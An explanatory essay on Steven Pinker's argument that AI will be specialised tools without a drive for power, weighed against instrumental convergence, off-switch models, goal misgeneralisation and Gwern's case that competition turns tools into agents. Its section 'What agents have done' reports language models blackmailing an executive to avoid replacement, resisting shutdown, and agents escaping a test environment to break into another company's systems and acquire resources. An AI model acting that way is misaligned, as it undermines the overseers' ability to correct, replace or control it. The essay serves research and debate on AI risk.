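# Steven Pinker's argument that AI will be tools, not power-seeking agents

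## What does Pinker claim about tools and agents?

Steven Pinker is a Harvard psychologist known for his books on language and the mind and for *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in which he argues that reason and science have steadily improved human life. Part of that book is about artificial intelligence. Some researchers and technologists fear that a machine much more capable than people could escape human control and seize power, or kill everyone. Pinker thinks this fear comes from a mistaken idea of intelligence. He expects AI to consist of many devices built for particular purposes, and thinks it should. He sees no reason why such devices would want power. He has defended this position for eight years, most recently in a public quarrel with the blogger Scott Alexander in autumn 2026.

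### The terms

A tool, in this debate, is a system that returns an answer, a prediction or a plan and leaves every action to a person. A route planner, for example, shows the way while the driver steers. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal without a person approving each step. If someone asks it to arrange a weekend in Lisbon, an agent might compare flights, pay for one and write to the hotel. A specialised system does one task or a narrow family of tasks, as a spam filter does. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a single system able to do most of the intellectual work people do, from accounting to drafting leases and planning drug trials. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which the system tries actions and the training process adjusts it toward those that score well. A program can learn a video game this way, pressing buttons almost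 at random at first and then favouring the ones that raised the score.

Pinker does not always distinguish how many things a system can do from how far it acts on its own. A driverless car and a chess engine that plays its own moves online are both narrow, but they act on their own. A chatbot that only answers questions may cover tax law, Sanskrit and plumbing, but its answers change nothing in the world until a reader acts on them. Proof that AI has become general is therefore not yet proof that it has become an agent, and even if machines stay specialised, people may not keep all the acting for themselves.

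### What Pinker has written and said

The pages on AI in *Enlightenment Now* also ran as a Popular Science article, *We’re told to fear robots*. Pinker rejects the argument that a machine cleverer than humans would domesticate or exterminate us, as humans have done to many other animals and technologically advanced societies have done, in much the same way, to less advanced ones. On this argument, nobody could stop the machine, because it could redesign itself to become even cleverer. Pinker compares this to worrying that jet planes will someday swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles. Engineers didn't need to copy the eagle's drive to hunt in order to surpass its flight.

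Pinker argues that people who fear AI will seek power are confusing intelligence with motivation. He defines intelligence as the ability to find novel means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In his account, humans are both clever and inclined to seek dominance because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both traits. A designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, blobs that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

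Pinker also describes intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", software modules that each hold knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in certain domains, rather than one substance that a machine could have in unlimited amounts. In his view, recognising faces, charming a mate and simulating the climate require different knowledge, which a machine has to acquire from the world one domain at a time. He concluded that AGI was "barely coherent" as a concept and "commercially dubious" as a product, and wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build one. That last claim was doubtful even then, since DeepMind's founders had set out in 2010 to build general intelligence and OpenAI published a charter about AGI in April 2018.

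Pinker argues that even a machine that wanted power would need people to make its chips and supply its electricity, and that without their cooperation it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". He grants that one can always imagine a Doomsday Computer that is malevolent, always on and tamper-proof, but his advice is "Don't build one." This is sound advice, but it helps only if builders can recognise such a machine beforehand and all of them refrain from building it.

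A machine without malice might also do harm by following an instruction too literally. In the standard example, a system told to make paper clips turns everything into paper clips, including people. Pinker calls such stories self-refuting because they require engineers who are brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge untested, and a machine that can rewire brains but cannot understand what its instructions meant. He considers weighing conflicting goals and recognizing a speaker's intention part of intelligence. This seems to conflict with his first point, because if being smart is different from wanting something, a system could understand what people meant and have no motive to act on it.

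*Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, Pinker's chapter in the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), repeats much of this word for word and adds an argument about society. He argues that laws, norms and institutions carry feedback, so a society that notices harm can correct its course and direct a technology to human purposes. He writes that prophets of doom ignore or badly underrate these institutions.

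He had also made this case in 2018, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's episode *Steven Pinker*. He said that a system's goals "will be whatever we set its goals as", and that telling an autonomous system to maximise its own power source would be plainly idiotic. He also doubted that anyone would bother to duplicate the human mind. We still build houses of wood because we have wood, he said, and someone who wants a machine to diagnose cancer wants it to do better than a doctor and does not care whether it works like one.

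Pinker remarked that if Elon Musk were serious about the threat of AI, he would stop making self-driving cars. Musk retorted that Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, like a car, and general AI with open-ended goals. When Fridman raised this, Pinker said the difference was irrelevant, since all engineered systems trade off several goals. Cars have brakes, for example, and a driverless car told to take the shortest route to the airport will not run over pedestrians. He thought a truly general intelligence would be even better at such trade-offs.

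Pinker said that engineers do not give a system massive control before testing it. If that culture changed radically, he said, "Then I would worry". He made an exception for weapons, whose purpose is to destroy, and called building nuclear weapons a massive mistake. By his own account, the Allies built them because they feared the Nazis would do so first, which is an uncomfortable precedent for anyone who relies on builders to abstain.

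Pinker states his preference for tools most plainly in a dialogue from late 2023, where he said we would do best to build AIs "as tools rather than as agents or rivals". The podcaster Joseph Walker had brought him together with the physicist David Deutsch for *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Deutsch holds that an AGI would be a person with rights and that forcing it to work for us would invite a slave revolt. Pinker asked why a powerful computer should mind being a slave if nobody had given it a craving for autonomy, and why it would need unlimited goals even if it might need unlimited knowledge to solve a problem. He was content to set a machine a task "with broad leeway", but he rejected the idea that better medicines or energy systems would require giving machines full physical and computational freedom. He argued that the space of possible solutions is so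 vast that a machine let loose in it would probably do worse than one with directions.

He also doubted that anyone needs a universal machine, such as one device that both flies passengers across the Atlantic and performs brain surgery. He thought it "just the wrong approach" to hope that ChatGPT would eventually drive. Deutsch disagreed about universality, pointing to the general-purpose chip in his washing machine.

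Walker also argued that the danger might come from the most reckless builder, and that a race could reward whoever cut corners on safety. Pinker replied that sophisticated systems take large networks of people to build, and that these networks are subject to the ordinary constraints on companies and institutions. This is a good answer to the fear that a teenager could build a dangerous system alone in a basement, but it doesn't address a race between large institutions.

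### Three premises and three uses of them

Together, these texts make an argument with three premises, though they come from different occasions and Pinker never presented them as a single proof.

1. *Specialisation.* Useful AI will consist of systems for particular tasks, because different problems need different knowledge and a dedicated device does each job more efficiently.
2. *Demand for tools.* Builders will want instruments that serve human purposes, and will have little use for autonomous agents.
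3. *No inbuilt drive.* A designed system seeks power only if someone gives it that goal, since the human appetite for dominance comes from natural selection and not from intelligence.

Pinker's argument depends most on the last premise, that designed systems have no drive for power. If that is true, a general-purpose agent would not seek power either, and whether AI was specialised or people preferred tools would hardly matter for preventing a takeover. This is essentially Pinker's reply to Musk. If the premise is false, the argument rests entirely on the other two. That is why his critics have challenged it with the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

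The engineer Eric Drexler defends specialisation with a more detailed model than Pinker's, describing advanced AI as a growing collection of services. Specialisation alone gives little protection, because a narrow system can act without supervision, as a driverless car does.

The essayist Gwern Branwen disputes the premise about demand for tools, arguing that competition turns tools into agents. This premise is also the vaguest of the three. Pinker told Fridman that the promise of autonomous vehicles was "spectacular", and an autonomous vehicle is an agent by the definition above. He seems to use "tool" to mean something that serves its owner's ends and has none of its own, which allows a great deal of unsupervised action. On that reading, the spread of AI agents would not refute him, but the premise would mean little more than that people will want machines that do what they are told, which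 nobody on the other side denies.

Pinker uses these premises in three ways. He predicts that people will build tools, and the phrase "commercially dubious" is part of that forecast. He advises people to build tools, as in the remark to Deutsch and the warning about the Doomsday Computer. He also claims that tools would be safe if people built them. Evidence against one of these may not count against the others. If the market filled with agents, the forecast would be wrong and the advice would be more urgent. If a tool caused a catastrophe by giving bad answers to people who trusted it, that would weaken the safety claim, whether or not agents were also on the market. Someone could also accept that tools are safe but reject the advice because they think agents are useful enough to justify the risk.

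### The exchange with Scott Alexander

Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe that it is safe and then kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. On 20 September 2026, Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate.

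Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), published by *Quillette*. He called formal debates a spectator sport that rewards zingers and settles nothing. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's brilliance and integrity, and said that he had never publicly criticised him. But he did not change his position on the substance. He wrote that most of the "doomer scenarios" were still "preposterous", and listed the paper-clip machine first.

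The letter contained four arguments. In the first, quoted in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026), Pinker restates the theory of gadgets, which holds that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered on 6 October that his argument didn't depend on anything so philosophical. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument that the improvement must stop just short of the human level.

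Alexander backed this with Pinker's record. In a 2022 debate, Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. By his account, Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum, and Alexander adds that an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. In 2023 Pinker said of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". These were poor predictions, and they count against Pinker's sense of what the gadget theory implies. Alexander's other evidence concerns specialisation: the models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without training aimed at those skills. But a model can get better at everything and still only answer questions, so this part of Alexander's reply does not weaken Pinker's arguments about the demand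 for tools and the absence of an inbuilt drive.

Pinker returned to the subject at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). He opened with the extermination scene from *AI 2027*, recalled his scepticism of 2018, and noted that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. In the subtitle he promises to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". Four days later Hollis Robbins (2026) graded both men's essays in the voice of Ayn Rand in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. The piece is satire and only loosely reliable on detail, but it has Pinker still holding that intelligence is a mechanism and that AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity is a safeguard against an apocalypse. The same day, Michael Shermer (2026) released *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, a podcast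 episode with Pinker that began with the old question of whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

Pinker has kept nearly all of the theory, and his concessions concern policy. The *Quillette* letter ran under the line "The dangers of AI are real", and Robbins reports that both men regard AI as dangerous and want it regulated but not banned, with legal liability among Pinker's safeguards. Little of this is new. In 2018 he told Fridman that irresponsible engineers might make regulation and legal responsibility necessary, and in the 2023 dialogue he treated it as an open question whether defenders would outwit someone who used AI to engineer a virus. His evidence has changed more clearly. In 2018 part of it was that nobody, to his knowledge, was trying to build AGI. The argument that Alexander quotes from the September letter is about the nature of intelligence and doesn't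 depend on whether companies are trying to build AGI.

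## Can a system with no drive for dominance still seek power?

Pinker's claim that designed machines have no inbuilt drive for power rests on an account of goals that his *Possible Minds* chapter takes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In this account, a system has a purpose if it compares the current state of the world with a goal state and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. Reasoning is a separate process of working out what follows from what, and it doesn't determine the goal. In people, Pinker writes, natural selection left reasoning "bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources", a bundle that an engineer doesn't need to copy.

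Pinker's opponents accept most of this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk to a wide public, calls the separation of goals from intelligence the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he says that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. They disagree with Pinker's next step, which is to infer that a system with no appetite for power will not pursue it.

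The passage from *AI 2027* that opens Pinker's November essay shows the difference. The AI spends about three months covering the land around the remaining humans with factories and solar panels, and kills them when they become "too much of an impediment". This may be far-fetched, but the AI in the story kills people to clear land for building, not because it has a lust for domination.

### Power as a means

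The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the underlying argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it into the thesis of instrumental convergence. Suppose a system has a goal concerning the future and chooses its actions by predicting how they will affect that goal. Staying on will usually serve the goal better than being shut down, because in most futures where the system is off, nobody is working on the goal any more. Having more money and computing power will usually help too, as will preventing anyone from changing the goal. This reasoning applies to almost any goal. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot, which he thought would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special precautions.

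People often seek money and influence as a means to other goals. A famine charity raises money and lobbies ministers even if nobody on its staff cares for wealth or influence. The reference article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a huge alien machine strung with superconducting cables. Someone who came across it could tell that it was built for some purpose without knowing which, because many purposes would call for such cables.

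In this debate, power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from shutdown beyond what a system's operators intend. The term describes behavior, so a system can seek power without having any feelings about it.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical form to the idea that a system can seek power without a drive for dominance in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simple example, one move shuts the system down and leads to a single outcome, while another keeps it running with three outcomes still within reach. Three quarters of all possible rankings of the four outcomes put one of those three first, which makes staying on the better move. With *n* outcomes open to a running system, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows. But engineers don't pick goals at random, and a theorem about optimal behaviour may not describe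 the system that training actually produces.

### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, gives a more everyday example in *Human Compatible* (2019). Someone tells a robot to fetch coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

Suppose the robot's only reward comes from delivering the coffee. Let *p* be the chance that someone switches it off on the way, and *q* the chance that it succeeds if nobody does. The robot succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)*q* if it leaves its switch alone, and *q* if it disables the switch first. Disabling the switch therefore raises its chance of success by *pq*, which is above zero however small *p* is. With *p* at 2% and *q* at 90%, the chance rises from 88.2% to 90%. This result follows from Pinker's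 own definition of purpose, since the missing coffee is a gap between the current state and the goal state, and a robot that is off can't close it.

The calculation assumes that the robot loses nothing by disabling the switch. If designers attach a penalty *c*, measured in the same units, the robot disables the switch only when *pq* is greater than *c*. In the example, any penalty above 0.018 is enough to stop it. This is Pinker's point about engineers balancing several goals, and it works for a known danger. But the designers have to anticipate the danger and set the penalty high enough for tasks that matter far more than coffee.

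The argument also applies only to a machine that meets three conditions. It must plan ahead, or the possibility of being switched off later will not affect what it does. It must also represent the fact that people can turn it off. A chess engine plans many moves ahead but represents only the game, so its plans cannot include preventing a shutdown. Finally, its goal must be open-ended. Even the goal of delivering one cup of coffee is open-ended if a robot maximises the probability of delivery, because it can always do a bit more, such as guarding the coffee machine or making a spare cup. A real limit has to cover time, resources and effort as well as the number of cups, and such limits are central to Drexler's services.

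A well-designed tool lacks an open-ended goal. If its task is to produce a good answer, the task ends when it gives the answer, and switching it off afterwards doesn't interfere with the task. It also can't act directly, but how much protection that gives depends on what people do with the answer. A tool may still have other abilities that matter here. A system that only returns answers may plan very well, and a chatbot can know a good deal about what it is and who runs it.

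### A planner that recommends itself

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, questions that protection in *Tools want to become agents* (2014). He imagines a tool that finds the best plan for reaching a goal with its controller's resources, such as money, energy and social influence. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be the most capable of them. Armstrong argues that the best plan for almost any goal will therefore be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal".

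A plan could give the tool that produced it more power without stating this openly. It could copy the tool into an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice. Suppose a hospital manager asks for the best way to shorten waiting lists. The top plan might give the tool control of the booking system, then of staff rotas, then of purchasing, and each step could be a sensible way to shorten the lists.

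One reader replied that a tool told to do something finite and then stop would stop. Armstrong answered that a tool that stops after suggesting a plan can still suggest one that makes it an agent. The reader countered that Google Maps, asked the way to Tunbridge Wells, doesn't give the route to Timbuktu. That is true, but Google Maps searches only over routes, and no route includes handing it control. Armstrong's case needs a planner that searches over a much broader range of plans, including plans that use the planner itself. He acknowledged that the open question was how far his toy example applied to the real world.

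The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong. A planner that ranks plans by their likely results has no goal that depends on whether anyone adopts them. Armstrong suggests that it might even mislead people about a plan's effects, but to do that it would need a goal beyond giving a good answer, and it would then no longer be a tool in any reassuring sense. Even without such a goal, the risk is worrying, because a person who can't judge a long and clever plan may approve it anyway, and the tool then becomes an agent with its owner's consent.

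### Would an intelligent machine know better?

Pinker's main reply, which he also gives to the paper-clip story, is that a machine that couldn't weigh conflicting goals or read its owner's intentions would be too stupid to be dangerous. He says the same of an AI that floods a town after being told to maintain the water level behind a dam. In remarks quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a system that pursues one goal and ignores all others "artificially stupid".

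This forecast of what machines would understand has held up well. Today's language models rarely misread a request as badly as the genie in a fairy tale, and a case for AI risk that still depends on machines taking requests too literally is out of date. But a system can understand what people want without acting on it, just as a con man understands his victim's intentions very well and doesn't serve them.

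Russell and Pinker discussed AI risk on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020, a year after Russell's book *Human Compatible* came out. Russell argues that the danger comes from the field's standard method, in which engineers write down a fixed objective and build a machine to optimise it. In his view, no written objective is ever complete, and a machine that is certain of its objective will treat the off switch as an obstacle. He would rather build machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but remain unsure what those preferences are.

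Russell worked out the effect with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to its owner, and only the owner knows which. If the robot acts without consulting the owner, the expected value is 2. If it leaves the switch alone and lets the owner decide, the owner will allow the good action and stop the bad one, which raises the expected value to 5. The robot therefore serves its own goal better by letting the owner switch it off. This advantage disappears if the robot is certain of the action's value, and it shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes. Russell's machine resembles the one Pinker describes, which weighs goals and reads intentions. Pinker thinks any truly intelligent system will be like this, while Russell thinks researchers still have to work out how to build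 it.

In *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019), the mathematician Olle Häggström recalls explaining the difference between instrumental and final goals at a panel in Brussels in October 2017. By his account, Pinker minutes later made an error that this explanation had already addressed. Häggström also recommends a detailed rebuttal of *Enlightenment Now* by the philosopher Émile Torres, who argues that Pinker attacks a straw man. On Torres's reading, Bostrom says that catastrophe is the default outcome only if nobody solves the problem of controlling such a machine, and Bostrom wants people to solve it.

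Häggström is hostile to Pinker, and much of his post is about Pinker's honesty and scholarship. But Pinker's later writing supports what Häggström says about goals. In a 2022 exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker was still mocking the idea that a tool would "develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* pointed out that the other side wasn't arguing this.

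Alexander's answer in October 2026 challenges a different part of the premise. According to Robbins's satirical summary, he holds that machines can have goals their builders never intended. Pinker had told Fridman that a system's goals would be whatever we set them to be. But engineers train a system by setting a scoring rule, and training keeps whatever behaviour happens to score well. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed how this can produce an unintended goal in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, still running and jumping competently. It had learned to go right, a goal nobody had given it. Running right is harmless, but a capable agent with an unintended goal would have the usual instrumental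 reasons to protect it.

### How strong is the thesis?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds gaps in the theory. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or keep more options open later, but none towards the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concludes that his results support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best, and warns that the dangers of AI are not easily identified by reasoning alone.

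In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler (2025) dispute even the bias towards preserving desires. They argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. If they are right, one reason to expect machines to resist correction is weaker than Bostrom supposed. But their argument doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which disables its off switch while it still has its goal.

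The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the thesis, and that none of its leading defences establishes one. An argument for human extinction has to show that a system would actually pursue power, and enough of it to disempower everybody, as well as that some extra power would help with most goals. The coffee robot example shows only that a system would disable its off switch.

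The pseudonymous writer Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Arepo, who disclaims expertise, classes the thesis with other sweeping predictions made before there was evidence, few of which have come true. Arepo also suspects that nobody can define the thesis well enough to test it. The poor record of such predictions is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show which step of the argument fails. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because the thesis is very hard to disprove if any acquisition of resources, however small, counts as confirmation.

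In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry doubts an assumption he finds in almost all takeover scenarios, that AI agents have unitary goals like ours. He also argues that a model which appears to deceive people isn't serving selfish ends. This is a fair description of a chatbot whose apparent aims change with the prompt, but the coffee robot needs only a goal that lasts as long as the errand.

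### What agents have done

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 language models from several developers as agents in situations where the theory predicts harmful behavior. In the best-known experiment, a model handled email for a fictional company and was told to pursue a particular business goal. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a system with different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the experimenters removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the blackmail almost disappeared.

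The results of one variation fit the theory badly. The researchers told models that the replacement would share their goal, so being replaced wouldn't set the goal back. Many still resorted to blackmail. Some reasoned that the new system might be less reliable, while others seemed to value their own survival. This raises a different problem for Pinker's argument. Natural selection didn't build these models, but they learned from text written by humans, whom it did shape, and they may have picked up some of the drives that accompany human intelligence.

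Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. It put the damaging secret next to the threat and left the model few other ways to protect its goal, so a system trained on fiction might have taken the affair as a cue for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was being tested. That makes it hard to dismiss the behaviour as play-acting for a test, but we can infer little from these percentages about how often anything similar would happen in an ordinary office.

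In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran a simpler test, closer to the coffee robot. While a model was solving a series of maths problems, a notice warned that its computer would soon shut down. The research report *Instrumental Convergence* gives the rate of resistance as 79% for OpenAI's o3 and above 90% for xAI's Grok 4. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated why, and found that the models they examined stopped resisting when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. Pinker could fairly say that those models were balancing goals once they were told which came first. But without that instruction they often put the maths first, even though nobody had asked them to value staying on.

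In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No experimenter had scripted this. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, takes it as evidence that misalignment is already a practical problem. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, date the first escapes inside OpenAI to May and describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. They are campaigners marking the anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they have strong reason to choose the most alarming description. Even so, Pinker's 2019 observation that "none of these programs has made a move toward taking over the lab" is no longer very reassuring.

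Arepo objects to how people have used instrumental convergence to explain the Hugging Face attack. A plainer explanation is that rewarding high scores in training can teach agents to cheat, and outside resources help them do it. On either explanation, the agents took access that their operators had not meant them to have, even though no one had given them power as a goal.

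## Does competition turn tools into agents?

Pinker expects builders to prefer tools. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had already described in 2012 how an advanced AI could be a tool. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a small group that hoped to design a safe superintelligent agent, and he thought its staff had overlooked this easier option. In the part of the critique reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he used Google Maps as his model. The program scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and tricking anyone would serve no purpose in this task.

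Karnofsky divided the work of such a program into two steps. First, it calculates which action would maximize a chosen measure, given its data. Then a tool explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instruction to act and keep all the intelligence. Karnofsky thought this should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", so unlike Pinker, he did not object to the idea of a general machine.

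Several readers pointed out that the same separation makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent. Karnofsky had heard the argument that teams racing for power would do this. He replied that such a programmer would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. His reply makes this step look like a reckless act by a few people, whereas Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published in 2016) that ordinary customers will ask for agents.

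Gwern argues that buyers will prefer AI systems that act without human approval, because approval takes time and money. Gwern also argues that a system learns and computes better when it chooses its own data, experiments and computations. If only the first claim is true, people who stick to tools lose speed and convenience, but if the second is also true, their machines will be less intelligent as well.

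### What human approval costs

The economic claim starts from Amdahl's law, a rule of computer engineering. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, no improvement in the machine can make the whole process more than 1/*h* times as fast. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer causes half the delay, a faster machine can at most double the trading system's speed. The person's share of the delay also grows as the machine improves, so the incentive to remove the person gets stronger.

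Suppose a company uses an AI system to decide on refund requests. If the system decides alone, taking a tenth of a second per request, it makes 288,000 decisions in eight hours. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each decision can check 960 in that time, so the company would need 300 reviewers to check them all.

People can also make the decisions worse. In "advanced chess", where humans team up with programs, grandmasters chose most of the moves at first and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mainly picked among the program's suggestions. Gwern says that from around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Gwern adds that people who rely on a machine's advice lose the skill to check it, as drivers do with satellite navigation.

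Newer evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software. The newsletter AI For Humans describes a study by the AI company Anthropic with 1,053 testers. People asked to approve an agent's commands caught 13.6% of the dangerous ones, while an automated check caught 89%. Anthropic cited this when it decided that from 14 August 2026 its coding agent, Claude Code, would by default stop asking permission for every step. The company had a commercial interest in that result, but it is plausible that people stop reading the commands after approving many of them in a day.

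Gwern's other economic point is that people want results. They use driving directions only to get somewhere, and most would rather not have to drive. He also cites YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning to account for the later effects of its recommendations. A lead developer called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years. But the old system also recommended videos without human approval, so the example is better evidence for the value of training on consequences than for the drawbacks of human review.

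Review is still worth its cost for some decisions. Let *e* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *d* the chance that a reviewer catches the mistake, *H* the harm it would do in dollars, and *r* the cost of the review. Ignoring delays and false alarms, review pays when *edH* is greater than *r*. Suppose a 30-second review costs 50 cents, based on a rate of $60 an hour, and one decision in 1,000 is wrong. If the reviewer catches half of the mistakes, review pays only when a mistake costs more than $1,000. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of them, the threshold rises to about $3,700. Under these assumptions, review is worth paying for when a mistake could delete a customer database or give a patient a fatal dose of a drug, but not when it would only issue a wrong $40 refund.

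Competition should therefore remove people from frequent, low-stakes decisions first and leave them the rare, high-stakes or irreversible ones. If the refund company sends 1% of its 288,000 decisions to people, three reviewers can handle them. Choosing that 1% is difficult because something has to recognise which decisions are dangerous, and a series of individually harmless decisions can add up to a large one, as in the hospital example.

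Karnofsky allowed for some of this. He wrote that people could give a tool more autonomy in collecting data by no longer reviewing particular steps once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. The rule is sensible for each step, but a company that keeps following it will end up with an agent.

### Does choosing its own actions make a system more intelligent?

Gwern supports the capability claim with a short proof. An agent can do whatever a tool can, because it can answer without acting, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. The proof compares only the best possible systems, so it doesn't show which kind is cheaper to build.

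Most of the essay is about how choice improves performance in practice. While producing an answer, a neural network can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on, a technique called attention that underlies today's language models. It can also choose how long to keep computing. During training, an algorithm can select the examples to learn from and the size of each adjustment. Another algorithm can search for better network designs, which researchers used to do by trial and error. A system that acts in the world can run whichever experiment it would learn the most from.

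The mathematics is clearest when a learner chooses its own data. Suppose a drug becomes toxic somewhere on a scale of 1,024 doses. A learner that tests the middle dose, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on, finds the threshold in 10 tests. A learner that receives results for random doses needs on the order of 1,000 to locate it as precisely. In a toy problem like this, choosing the examples reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Real problems are seldom this simple, and the gains from well-chosen experiments are usually smaller.

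A system that acts can also create data that nobody has recorded. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman strength and produced positions that appeared in none of those games. Gwern argues that a system trained only on records of competent people lacks data on the situations those people avoid. Programs that had learned Go only from human games could have serious trouble with bad strategies that no human in the records would have played. Similarly, a recording of random robot arm movements would probably contain no successful grips to learn from. Gwern grants that systems that choose their own actions are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

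Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied in 2023 that agents are useful and people will build them, but that most of the intelligence comes from prediction on static data. A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous fixed body of text, and it can take trillions of training steps because it never has to act and wait for a reward. Barak estimated that prediction took 99.9% of the computation used for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. He called the result an "intelligence forklift", to which developers add a light adapter to make a chatbot or a stock-trading agent.

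This described the models of 2023 well, but training has changed since. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In this kind of training, a program usually checks the model's final answers, and the training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that such training, without worked examples, had raised a model's score on a hard mathematics competition from about 16% to more than 70%. Developers have since extended the method to tasks in which the model runs code and uses other software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*, credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics. The method is harder to apply where success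 is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

Barak is still right that the process starts with prediction, since DeepSeek began with a model that had already learned a great deal that way. But the adapter is no longer so light, and models learned some of their current abilities through trial and error. That supports Gwern's view of learning, though a model trained this way may still only answer questions.

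Gwern uses the word "agency" for everything from attention to buying and selling shares. The argument about power-seeking applies only to a system that plans ahead, represents the fact that people can stop it, and has an open-ended goal. A network that weighs some words in a sentence more heavily than others meets none of these conditions, and neither does an algorithm that picks its next training image. Gwern suggests that Google Maps is a "secret agent" because Google constantly tests changes on its users and keeps those that increase traffic to the service. Such a system may well send too many cars down a quiet street, but it has no plan that a shutdown would interrupt. If it counts as an agent, then agents have been common for years and most of them pose no risk of takeover.

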